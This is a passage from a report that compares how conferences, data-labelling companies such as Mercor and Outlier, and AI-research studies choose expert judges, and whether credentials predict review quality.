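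A larger pool can also improve the match between papers and reviewers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) warns reviewers that they will sometimes receive papers outside their subfield, because a close match depends on who is in the pool. A doctoral student who has written two papers on speech recognition may judge a paper on that topic better than a professor of machine translation does. ARR also limits the harm one weak reviewer can do. It asks area chairs to include at least one reviewer per paper who is no longer a student. Area chairs can also discount a poor review, although one with twelve papers will find this harder.

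How accurate reviews need to be also depends on what the conference is for. Reiter argues that the ACL community should agree on the purpose of its conferences before changing ARR. If the main purpose is to exchange ideas, a rough check for soundness may be enough, and many more people can provide one. If acceptance is supposed to identify the best work for employers and funders, mistakes do more harm and the case for experienced judges is stronger.

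ARR expected that its emergency measures might reduce review quality, but it had increased workloads at the same time and did not separate the two effects. It also lists inexperienced reviewers' lack of training as one reason peer review is inconsistent. Its 2025 rules let authors who met the threshold ask for an exemption if they felt they lacked the expertise. Someone can become a coauthor on two or three papers by running experiments well, without learning enough of the earlier literature to notice when a submission repeats it. Lowering the threshold probably admits more such people, and an overloaded area chair will find it hard to detect this weakness.

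Lower standards for reviewers may also attract more papers. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, describes a "review death spiral" in which noisier reviewing gives authors more reason to submit sloppy work in the hope of getting lucky, and the extra submissions make reviewing noisier still. She reports that TMLR now receives 500 submissions in 19 days, down from about 60 days. If she is right, an organiser who responds to each surge by admitting weaker reviewers will help cause the next one. The October cap addresses this danger, so a broader criterion is easier to defend now than in May, when ARR had no limit on submissions.

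Some critics link the lower bar to errors in published papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that nearly 300 papers published at three ACL conferences in 2024 and 2025 cite works that do not exist, and notes that ARR lowered its qualification bar in 2025. The link is weak, because the count includes papers from 2024, before the change. Experienced reviewers may not check every reference either. At ACL in 2026, reviewers caught many such papers, but the organisers later found over 100 more among the accepted papers by using a software tool and checking its results by hand. For this type of error, a systematic check is a better remedy than a stricter publication requirement for reviewers.

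A fairer test would compare the reviews of people admitted under the old and new thresholds, ideally on the same papers. ARR is well placed to run one because, since May 2026, its agreements with authors and reviewers have allowed it to collect review scores before and after the authors' replies, along with the authors' complaints about reviews. ARR could use those records to check whether the newer reviewers disagree more with their colleagues or attract more complaints. To find out whose judgements were right, it would also need later evidence about the papers, such as whether other teams could reproduce the results.

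## How do data companies screen the experts they hire?

Conferences mostly recruit reviewers who already publish in the field. Data companies, which hire people to write and grade training material for AI developers, have to choose among strangers who apply online. They can require the same degrees and papers as a conference, but they also interview and test applicants, which none of the conference rules requires. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, and Outlier, a platform run by the older data company Scale AI, both publish guides that describe most of the application process.

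### Applying to Mercor

Mercor screens its experts with an AI interview that grew out of a tool for hiring programmers. The company began by matching software developers in India with American start-ups. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, the founders did this by hand until mid-2023, then built an AI interviewer that ran 20-minute video assessments. Mercor expanded into AI training only in 2024 and 2025.

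An applicant uploads a CV, completes the assessments for a role and confirms that they are legally allowed to work. The required background varies widely. PitchMeAI's *Want to get hired at Mercor?* reproduces an advertisement for generalists that required clear reasoning but no formal education, so belonging to Mercor's network does not show that someone has a degree.

The interview comes next. Mercor's *AI Interview* says that an AI system asks questions fitted to the role, then transcribes and evaluates the answers, usually in about 20 minutes. Some interviews cover the applicant's past work in depth, and others test language or reasoning. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor's staff then review the interview. But Mercor tells applicants only that human reviewers "may" look at assessments, so a person may not check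 every result.

Mercor describes the interview as a measure of domain knowledge and communication skills. Both are useful in a rater, but answering a question about a flaw is easier than noticing the flaw unprompted. Ana and Ben, who gave top marks to the faulty lie detector, might both have been able to explain in an interview why training and test questions must not overlap. Good judges may also fail the interview because they think slowly or speak hesitant English. Interviews are in English unless a role specifies otherwise, and Mercor warns applicants that the system may interrupt a long silence.

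Mercor lets applicants take a practice interview as often as they like and retake the real one up to three times. It asks them to save retakes for technical problems, but "Improve performance" is among the reasons they can select. Mercor considers only the latest attempt, and hiring managers can see how many times an applicant retook the interview. Because Mercor does not disclose scores, applicants cannot choose to stop at their best one. Earlier attempts still give them practice, so a later score may partly reflect that practice.

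Mercor's guides describe written forms, multiple-choice questions, and cognitive or task-based assessments, although one guide calls the interview the company's only screening method. Applicants can submit most of these forms and tests only once, and may not use AI tools unless Mercor explicitly permits it. One result can count towards several roles, though its weight may differ between them. Reusing results saves applicants time, but a test chosen for one project can miss an ability that another project needs.

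After screening, much of the work involves rubrics, which are lists of what an answer should gain or lose points for. Testing whether someone can follow a rubric shows whether they read carefully and apply a given standard consistently. It shows much less about whether they would notice something the rubric left out, because people can apply a rubric without the knowledge needed to write a good one. If a rubric for the lie-detector study had given credit for high accuracy and a clear write-up but had no item on overlapping questions, Ana and Ben would have matched the expected score and Chloe would have looked like the careless rater.

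Mercor comes closest to testing the job itself with a paid sample of work. Mercor's *Work Trial* describes a project-like task of about four to six hours, which the project lead reviews before deciding whether to make an offer. For a research rater, the task could be to judge the same papers or plans that the project needs judged. The trial's value would then depend on the project lead's own judgement, which may not have been tested, and the trial may favour candidates who share the lead's blind spots. Not every role includes a trial, and Mercor also lets hiring managers make offers based on past interviews and assessments.

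### Identity, degrees and monitoring

Mercor checks experts' ability before making an offer and their honesty afterward. Mercor's *ID Verification* requires a government identity document and a short selfie video, and experts usually have to repeat the process for each new offer. An outside firm also runs a background check covering criminal records, sanctions lists, professional discipline, lawsuits and adverse media reports. A cleared check stays valid for five years.

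It is unclear whether anyone confirms an applicant's degree. *ID Verification* describes the background check as covering employment and education history, and Mercor's index of guides mentions credentials, but the guide to the background check describes no step for confirming a degree. A developer paying for raters with doctorates has good reason to ask who checked them. Even a confirmed doctorate may be years old and in a different subfield.

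On many projects, contractors run a desktop program called Insightful that records their hours. Mercor also checks work for accuracy, consistency and completeness through a quality-assurance process, and collects endorsements from teammates in weekly surveys. It can remove people from a project for poor performance. Continued checking could in principle correct a mistake made at the interview, because the company sees far more of a person's work than any entrance test could contain. But Mercor does not explain in its definition of quality assurance how a checker decides that a rating is accurate. Accuracy is easy to judge when a task has a known answer and hard to judge when two competent researchers could disagree about a research plan.

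### Outlier and the single-attempt test

Outlier's general screening typically takes 30 to 90 minutes, according to *Become the expert that AI learns from*. Applicants create a profile, import and review their skills, verify their identity and then verify their skills. They need a CV, a LinkedIn profile, and an identity document and phone from their country of residence. Each project then adds its own training.

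The usual minimum is undergraduate-level expertise. Outlier prefers graduate students and people with a master's degree or doctorate, but encourages people to apply even if they are unsure they meet every requirement. These standards may be reasonable for a company whose projects range from Danish to mathematics. A new computer science graduate can judge whether a program runs or a textbook answer is right, but an undergraduate degree rarely provides the research experience that ICML asks of its reviewers. An older Scale AI posting, *PhD Data Partner, Contract*, required a completed doctorate. It could be in sociology or history as well as computer science, since contractors wrote and answered questions in their own subjects.

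Other companies place more weight on one test. AfterQuery's *Assessments* describes a separate unpaid test for each pool of experts, designed to resemble real project work. Candidates get one attempt and are not told whether they passed, and a result in one pool does not carry over to another. iMerit is nearly as strict. Its *Skills & Assessments* states that test results are final in almost all cases. Allowing only one attempt makes a test harder to rehearse, which should reduce the number of unqualified people who pass, but it also turns away good judges who misread an instruction.

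Mercor and Outlier describe these steps without reporting how well the people who pass later judge, or how many of those who fail would have judged well. An interview can treat everyone alike and still measure the wrong thing, so Mercor's claim that its interview is consistent and fair does not show that it selects good raters.

### Advertisements for people to judge research

Some job postings recruit people specifically to judge machine-learning research. In a 2025 posting titled *Machine Learning Researchers*, Mercor sought people to compare AI-written research plans for clarity, feasibility and technical soundness, with the aim of making language models better brainstorming partners. It preferred applicants with five years of applied machine-learning experience or a relevant PhD. The job also included implementing and testing research plans in Python. Raters who do this find out whether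 a plan works, which conference reviewers rarely do, and over time the company could learn which raters' predictions were correct.

Another posting, Mercor's *STEM PhD (AI Subject Matter Experts)*, was for a study of the quality, novelty and rigour of machine-learning papers. Contractors would read the papers and inspect the code and experiment logs behind them. A reviewer with the logs can see, for instance, that researchers ran an experiment ten times and reported the best result, which is easy to miss from the finished paper alone.

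OpenTrain, another company that recruits such workers, set the strictest requirements. Its *ML Research Paper Reproduction Evaluator* role required a PhD and at least two publications at leading conferences. The job was to rank several attempts to reproduce the same paper and justify the ranking in writing. This is arguably easier than rating a new idea, because the rater can compare each attempt with the original paper. Yet the requirements are higher than those for comparing research plans, where the rater has to predict an outcome that nobody has yet observed.

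In mid-2026, Mercor's *ML Research PhD Experts (ICML / NeurIPS / ICLR Publications)* set similar terms for a small pilot. Applicants needed a PhD in machine learning or a closely related field and at least one main-conference paper at one of the three venues, and Mercor strongly preferred two or more. Mercor's criterion and ICML's would pick different people, and neither shows who judges research better. A third-year doctoral student with two first-author ICML papers can review for ICML but doesn't qualify for Mercor's pilot without a PhD. A recent PhD graduate who is sixth author on a single NeurIPS paper meets Mercor's minimum but not ICML's, which counts only papers by a primary author.

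Time pressure may partly explain the reliance on papers. Mercor wanted both "exceptional candidate quality" and fast turnaround, with first results due in late July, which may have left little time for a trial.

Two other postings, both from Mercor, come closer to screening for judgement. In *Research experts for frontier AI ML open questions*, Mercor sought doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers from "top-tier institutions" with strong judgement about significance, tractability and research quality, which are almost exactly the abilities that researchers call taste. But a person's university is a weak guide to their taste. Applicants for Mercor's *AI Research Scientist* listed their publications on a form, and Mercor said it might request sample evaluations to confirm their expertise. Sample evaluations would show how applicants actually read a paper, so it is odd that Mercor did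 not require them from everyone.

### When someone else does the work

Every check described so far concerns the person who applied. But *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading accounts at data companies. Outlier accounts were the most common, but sellers also offered accounts at CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

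People trade Outlier accounts because Outlier pays workers according to where they live. A worker in Kenya can earn more by buying a Spanish or Canadian account, or by doing the work for its owner for a share of the pay. Workers hide their location with residential proxies, which route their internet traffic through a home connection in the account's country.

Bird and Schepers posed both as buyers of accounts and as an owner seeking workers. As buyers, they pretended to be a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number used a Spanish proxy to start opening an Outlier account in the name they had invented. Outlier sent a code to their phone and then asked for photo identification, and they stopped there. The man said he obtained ten such accounts a day. Another seller took $100 for an account, demanded $50 more and never delivered it. When they advertised for people to work on an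 account for 40% of its earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One offered to do maths, chemistry and biology tasks, and said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him half.

This is good evidence that a market exists, but poor evidence of its size. The reporters never completed a false registration or obtained a working account, and the sellers had reason to exaggerate. One man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If he was telling the truth, Outlier's fraud detection works at least some of the time, but one person was still able to gather 40 accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work.

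The investigation does not show that account trading has reached projects that judge machine-learning research, where smaller teams may make it harder to hide. If it did, the developer would lose the expert's opinion. The substitute might be a capable judge, but the company's interview, degree check and work sample would be evidence about someone else. If one person worked through three accounts, their ratings would also look to the developer like agreement among three raters.

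Mercor repeats its selfie check when a contractor accepts a new offer, which should stop some people who have bought accounts. The check is less useful against an account owner who passes it and then gives the work to someone else. Time-tracking software has the same weakness because it doesn't establish who worked the hours. Contractors may also use language models to rate responses or write explanations. Mercor forbids this, but a company that relies on a written promise would probably miss most offenders, since ICML needed a trap to catch reviewers who broke a similar rule.

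### What the headcounts count

Data companies advertise very large numbers of experts, but the numbers measure different things. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), gives the company's largest figure, a network of more than five million. Much smaller figures appear in press reports such as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) and Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. Scale AI's figures appear in its own marketing, including Outlier's *Where the world's foremost experts shape the future of AI* and Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI*.

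| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 million | Experts in Mercor's network | Foody |
| 30,000 | Contractors Mercor hired during 2025, 80% of them in the United States | Angelo, from a Mercor spokesperson |
| 30,000 | Contractors Mercor pays every day | The Star |
| More than 5,000 | People on one Mercor project for Meta at its peak | Briefly; Mercor disputes the report |
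| More than 700,000 | Graduates "working and earning" on Outlier, or master's and doctoral students it has "onboarded" | Outlier |
| More than 900,000 | "Verified experts" on Outlier | Outlier |
| More than 1 million | Experts Outlier has helped to gain experience of AI work | Outlier |
| "Millions" | Experts Scale AI has "deployed" | Scale AI |

Mercor's two figures of 30,000 are easy to confuse. One is the number of people hired over a year, many of whom may have left, and the other is the number paid on a given day. Mercor has also said that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. The daily figure is about 0.6% of its network.

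The five million experts in Mercor's network cannot all be working at once, although Foody writes that they are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Mercor pays its contractors a little over $4 million a day, or about 80 cents per member of the network. The way Mercor recruits helps explain this. When it closed its posting for published machine-learning researchers, it directed applicants to a standing "talent network" that stays open whether or not there is a matching project. People can evidently join such a list and wait a long time for work.

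Outlier's figures are also imprecise. The same recruiting page puts the number of graduates working on the platform at both 700,000 and 900,000, perhaps because Outlier updated only one figure. It also gives 700,000 as the number of master's and doctoral students alone, although a college graduate may be neither. Outlier reports paying more than $600 million to its 900,000 verified experts, an average of roughly $670 each over the platform's history. That is about 13 hours of work at the $50 an hour that the older Scale AI posting offered to people with doctorates. Some contributors must have earned far more, so many others probably did only a few tasks or none.

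These totals don't separate out the people who could judge machine-learning research. Projects that need them recruit fewer people. Mercor wanted about 50 experts per field for its work on open research questions, and only "a small group" for the 2026 pilot that required a doctorate and a conference paper.

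## How have studies of AI-produced research chosen their judges?

Researchers who test whether AI systems can do research also need expert judges, but only dozens rather than the thousands a conference needs. Several of their studies describe the judges in enough detail to compare the selection criteria with the people selected.

### From "expert" to an entry rule

The best-known of these studies is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). It compared 49 ideas written by language-processing researchers with 49 from an AI system that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. It also included a third set of 49 that Si had picked by hand from the system's output.

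Writers and reviewers of ideas for the study needed at least one paper at a major AI venue, such as NeurIPS, ICML or one of the ACL conferences. The organisers checked this on Google Scholar. They advertised on social media, at a conference and in a Slack channel with 1,426 language-processing researchers. For logistical reasons, they accepted only people in the United States. Of the 79 people who reviewed ideas, 24 had also written one, but nobody reviewed their own.

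The one-paper rule is about as lenient as ICLR's for 2027, but most of the reviewers it admitted were far above the minimum. All had at least two papers on Google Scholar, and the median was 13. Most were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and 72 of the 79 had already reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. The results therefore show how people with about a dozen papers judge ideas, but are weak evidence of how someone who only just qualifies would judge them. Another group could use the same rule, advertise elsewhere and get much less experienced reviewers.

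Later studies used different criteria. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited eleven people with reviewing experience. These raters scored 192 documents from four areas of machine learning, half of them AI-written proposals and half papers from 2026, without being told which was which. This criterion is loose, since a person with "reviewing experience" may have done one review or fifty.

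Baig and colleagues chose ten researchers for their experience in AI safety, which ranged from six months to four years, and had them score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The standard for a top score was a full-time safety researcher's proposal, and someone six months into the field may have had few chances to learn what one looks like. Six months is also less experience than ICML expects of its reviewers.

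### How far the judges agreed

Si and colleagues measured reviewer agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how well the other half's scores separated those groups. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gave 71.9% for ICLR's 2024 reviews of papers on language models.

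Si and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap in agreement is that their reviewers had no experimental results to look at. This is plausible because most of their reviewers had also reviewed for major conferences, so the two groups probably had similar qualifications. Conference reviewers can also read one another's reviews before giving a final score, which would raise their agreement.

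Reviewers agreed little on single ideas, but on average they rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues also compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea. The 70 reviewers who had seen both gave the AI ideas an average of 0.94 points more for novelty, so a few lenient reviewers cannot explain the difference. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. They correlated strongly with the scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

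Baig and colleagues found even less agreement at first, but then kept only some of the judgements. Four researchers scored the proposals written for each prompt, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences held with "strong" confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

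Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points. They estimated agreement at 77% for the 92 pairs that remained, and at 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

Agreement among the same ten people was 49% or 83%, depending on which of their judgements counted. The gap between the 83% and the 56.1% from 2024 doesn't show that the safety researchers were the better judges, because the 2024 calculation included judgements that reviewers were unsure about, while Baig and colleagues had removed such judgements.

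### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Agreement can't show whether the 2024 reviewers were right about the AI ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having researchers turn 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, into finished projects. The organisers looked at candidates' profiles and interviewed them, because poor execution would make a good idea look bad. They took on 66 people, and 43 finished. Each person chose topics they knew and received a random idea from one of those topics, without learning whether a person or an AI system had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

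Fifty-eight reviewers then judged the papers and code. They came from a similar population to the 2024 group and had a median of 11 papers. According to the 2025 paper's acknowledgements, 19 of them had also been reviewers in 2024. Twenty were at Stanford, where the organisers work, so the group may have judged more alike than 58 unconnected people would.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
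|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower average scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the 2024 reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

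The 2025 reviewers gave the human ideas almost the same scores as before for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so stricter reviewing cannot explain the result. They also rated the two sets of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, which makes poorer work on the AI ideas an unlikely cause.

Part of the drop came from proposed human studies that were impractical to run. One AI idea proposed asking native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a 2024 reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a 2025 reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a human study in this way, and no human ideas did. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

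The larger reason seems to be that the 2025 reviewers could see what the 2024 reviewers had to guess. In 2024, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the method might be ineffective. In 2025, almost all the reviewers considered the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which the 2024 reviewers had rarely mentioned.

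The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not make an idea less original. Some 2024 reviewers may have missed earlier work, even though 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. Disappointing results may also have led the 2025 reviewers to give lower scores on everything else. The 2025 reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, but the same rule applied to the human ideas, whose novelty scores barely changed.

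The scores given to ideas on paper also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For effectiveness, which reviewers first predicted and could later check against results, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, each with two to four reviews in 2024. Scores this noisy could hide a modest ability to predict success, but are unlikely to hide a strong one.

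The 2024 and 2025 reviewers had similar credentials, and some were the same people, but the 2025 reviewers had results to judge and reached different conclusions. A publication record therefore did not stop reviewers from overrating persuasive AI proposals. The organisers did not compare other selection criteria, which might have done no better. The finding applies most directly to people who rate ideas or plans, and much less to those who review finished papers. It is also limited to ideas about prompting language models, the only kind studied.

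### Experts who compete instead of judging

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the problem of unreliable ratings by having experts attempt research tasks instead of rating research. They recruited 24 people who had research experience directly related to one of the eight tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same AI programmer and the same 40 hours of computing on one processor that each AI model received. A program scored the results on data that neither the experts nor the models had seen.

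Experts could take part on the strength of their background, but Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. At least two experts attempted each task, and three did on average. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, a habit that would also be useful in a judge. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

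The choice of experts still affects the main result, because Jaffe and Sherburn report each model's performance relative to the human baseline. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model gets a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert on every task had been twice as efficient, that average would have been about 1.15, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. Recruiting ten people per task instead of three could have narrowed the lead somewhat, since the best of ten attempts is usually better than the best of three.

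Scores could not show whether the submissions contained new ideas, so Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access, Fable 5.0, assess their novelty. It classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was missing from the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, and classed 72% of the experts' submissions as combinations of known methods.

### Why a doctorate suits exam questions better

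GPQA, a widely used test of AI models' scientific knowledge, required the people who wrote and checked its graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry to have a doctorate in the field or be studying for one. They did not need to have published anything.

The rule suits that job because each question has a right answer. If a question writer makes a mistake, other experts can answer the question themselves and notice that their answers differ from the official one, so a false accept is fairly easy to detect. A doctorate is also good evidence of the ability needed, since doctoral training requires people to learn what their field already knows.

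Someone who judges new research has no answer key and must notice flaws unprompted, like the one Ana and Ben missed in the lie-detector study. They may also have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. In Goldman's terms, a doctorate is better evidence that a person knows the literature than that they can answer new questions correctly.

AI models provide some evidence that it is possible to have one of these abilities without the other. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of practical tasks, but Baig and colleagues found that both were near chance at predicting which safety proposals ten researchers would prefer. The same may not be true of people, and the models could have had good reasons to disagree with the researchers.

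GPQA's rule and the one-paper rule would admit many of the same people. Most of the 2024 reviewers were doctoral students or had doctorates, so they would probably have met a rule like GPQA's in their own subject. But that rule would also have admitted doctoral students in their first month, who may never have written or reviewed a paper.

### How much depends on who was admitted?

| Study | Entry rule | What the people did | Main result |
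|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 | One paper at a major AI venue, checked on Google Scholar | 79 reviewed human and AI ideas | AI ideas scored higher for novelty |
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | Similar background to the 2024 reviewers | 58 reviewed 43 finished projects | AI ideas lost more than human ideas |
| Baig and colleagues | Six months to four years in AI safety | 10 scored 135 AI proposals | Best model matched 60% of the chosen preferences |
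| Zhong and colleagues | Reviewing experience | 11 scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers | AI proposals scored lower on every measure of quality |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Research experience related to the task | 24 attempted the tasks themselves | Best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| GPQA | Doctorate held or in progress | Wrote and checked exam questions | A test of knowledge, with no ratings of research |

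The reviewers in 2024 rated the AI ideas at least as highly as the human ones overall. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues used mostly newer models, but their reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 39 out of 100 and the human papers 49. The gap was largest for expected success, at 20 points, and smallest for presentation, at 4.

The choice of reviewers could account for part of this difference. Eleven people wrote the 384 reviews, two per document, so each wrote about 35. If one reviewer disliked AI writing and marked every AI proposal 30 points too low, the AI average would fall by almost 3 points. About four such reviewers could produce the whole 11-point gap in overall ratings. In 2024, reviewers wrote fewer than four reviews each on average, so one such reviewer would have had hardly any effect.

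But the studies also differed in the human work they compared with AI work. The 2024 writers had ten days, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, close to the middle. Zhong and colleagues used research that people had considered worth finishing and writing up. A reviewer with unchanged standards could therefore prefer AI ideas to the human ideas from 2024 and still prefer the 2026 papers to AI proposals.

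Reviewers also found it easier to recognise the AI work in the later study. In the 2024 study, a language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and experts in a small test did no better than chance at telling human ideas from AI ones. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers labelled the work AI-generated in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers. One reviewer mistook a human paper for AI work and gave it 25 overall, while a proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed for a human paper received 75. Reviewers may have given some work lower scores because they suspected AI had written it, or they may have suspected AI because they thought the work was poor.

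None of these studies gave the same documents to groups of reviewers chosen under different rules, so their results can't show how much the choice of rule matters. The safest comparison is between the ideas on paper in 2024 and the finished projects in 2025, because the reviewers' backgrounds were much the same. The AI ideas' average overall score was almost two points out of ten lower when reviewers saw the results.

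## Do degrees, publications and experience predict good judgement?

Researchers who study peer review have come closer to testing entry rules by comparing reviewers' backgrounds with the quality of their reviews. Among people who already review, they found that rank, publications and years of experience predict very little about review quality, and that newcomers often do as well as senior reviewers or slightly better. Medical journals have the longest record of such data because some of their editors grade the reviews they receive.

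### What medical journals have found

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) followed 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who wrote 2,856 reviews over four years. Editors graded each review from 1 to 5, and the reviewers answered a survey about their training and careers. On average, the reviewers had finished their hospital training almost 16 years earlier, and 61% were associate or full professors.

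Callaham and Tercier looked for reviewer characteristics that separated acceptable reviews (rated 3 or more) from unacceptable ones, and excellent reviews (4 or 5) from satisfactory ones (3). Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a grant-funded project made no significant difference in either comparison. After adjustment for the other characteristics, working at a university-run hospital predicted better reviews in both comparisons (odds ratios 1.85 and 1.42). Experience of reviewing grants predicted only whether a review was acceptable (1.89), and membership of an editorial board predicted only whether it was excellent rather than satisfactory (1.79).

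These effects are small in practice. Editors found 93% of all the reviews acceptable, and an odds ratio of 1.85 would raise that chance to about 96%. Even with every characteristic in the survey, the statistical model predicted review quality barely better than chance. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, it would rank the acceptable one higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For excellent and satisfactory reviews, the figure was 53%.

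Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies, by Stossel (1985), Evans and colleagues (1993), Black and colleagues (1998) and Kliewer and colleagues (2005).

| Study | What editors rated | Who wrote the better reviews | What made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stossel | A year of reviews at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* | Reviewers without high rank and reputation | – |
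| Evans and colleagues | Reviews by 201 internists of 131 manuscripts | People under 40; people at leading institutions | Number of publications, senior posts, editorial-board membership |
| Black and colleagues | Reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ* | People under 40; people trained in epidemiology or statistics | Publication experience, academic post, current research |
| Kliewer and colleagues | A year of reviews at a radiology journal | Younger people; people in academic practice | Rank, years of reviewing |
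| Callaham and Tercier | 2,856 reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | People at university-run hospitals | Rank, training in critical appraisal, leading a funded project |

More than one of these studies found that younger reviewers and those with university posts did better, but the effects are mostly weak. At the *BMJ*, age and statistical training together explained only 2% of the variation in review quality, a correlation of about 0.14. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) points out that Callaham and Tercier did not find the same benefit from statistical training. In their sample, reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did better in simple comparisons, with odds ratios of 1.66 and 1.31.

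Evans and colleagues reported a much stronger pattern. A reviewer who was under 40, worked at a leading institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the manuscript had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. But editors rated the reviews, and they may have favoured those by people they knew.

Only two of these studies, Evans and Black, tested whether publication records, the criterion that conferences rely on most, predict good judgement, and neither found that they do. Callaham and Tercier left publication records out because extracting them from CVs takes work and people classify the entries differently. None of the studies tested a doctorate as an entry requirement. Callaham and Tercier's reviewers had all finished their medical training, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

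Reviewers do not seem to improve with practice either. *Peer Review*, a guide to reviewing, describes a 14-year study by Callaham and McCulloch (2011) in which most reviewers' quality scores fell over time. The study compared each reviewer's later scores with their earlier ones, so a difference between generations cannot explain the fall. Luck may explain some of it. If a journal keeps reviewers whose first few reviews scored well, some of them will have been lucky, and their later scores will drop even if their ability does not.

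Training peer reviewers has produced little lasting improvement. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, then compared their reviews of three manuscripts sent several months apart. According to a summary by the non-profit ASAPbio, the self-taught group wrote slightly better reviews than the untrained group, but the gain was too small to matter to editors. Both trained groups found more major errors at first, but this advantage was gone six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four trials with 616 reviewers, reports no effect of workshops, courses, mentoring or feedback on the quality of reviews. But the trials' results varied widely and many participants may have dropped out, so a modest benefit remains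 possible.

### Can anyone grade a review?

All these results depend on someone's opinion of a review. Callaham and Tercier's editors combined six components into one score, while Black's editors used a checklist with seven components and an overall rating. A review can meet typical checklist criteria, such as covering the whole paper, supporting its own claims and giving constructive advice, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

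In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable ratings of peer reviews were at NeurIPS 2022. They asked 7,740 authors, reviewers and area chairs to rate reviews from 1 to 7. In one experiment, they padded ten reviews with useless text, such as the paper's abstract, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people who had not handled the papers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Area chairs, whose ratings conferences often use to reward reviewers, also rated the padded versions higher.

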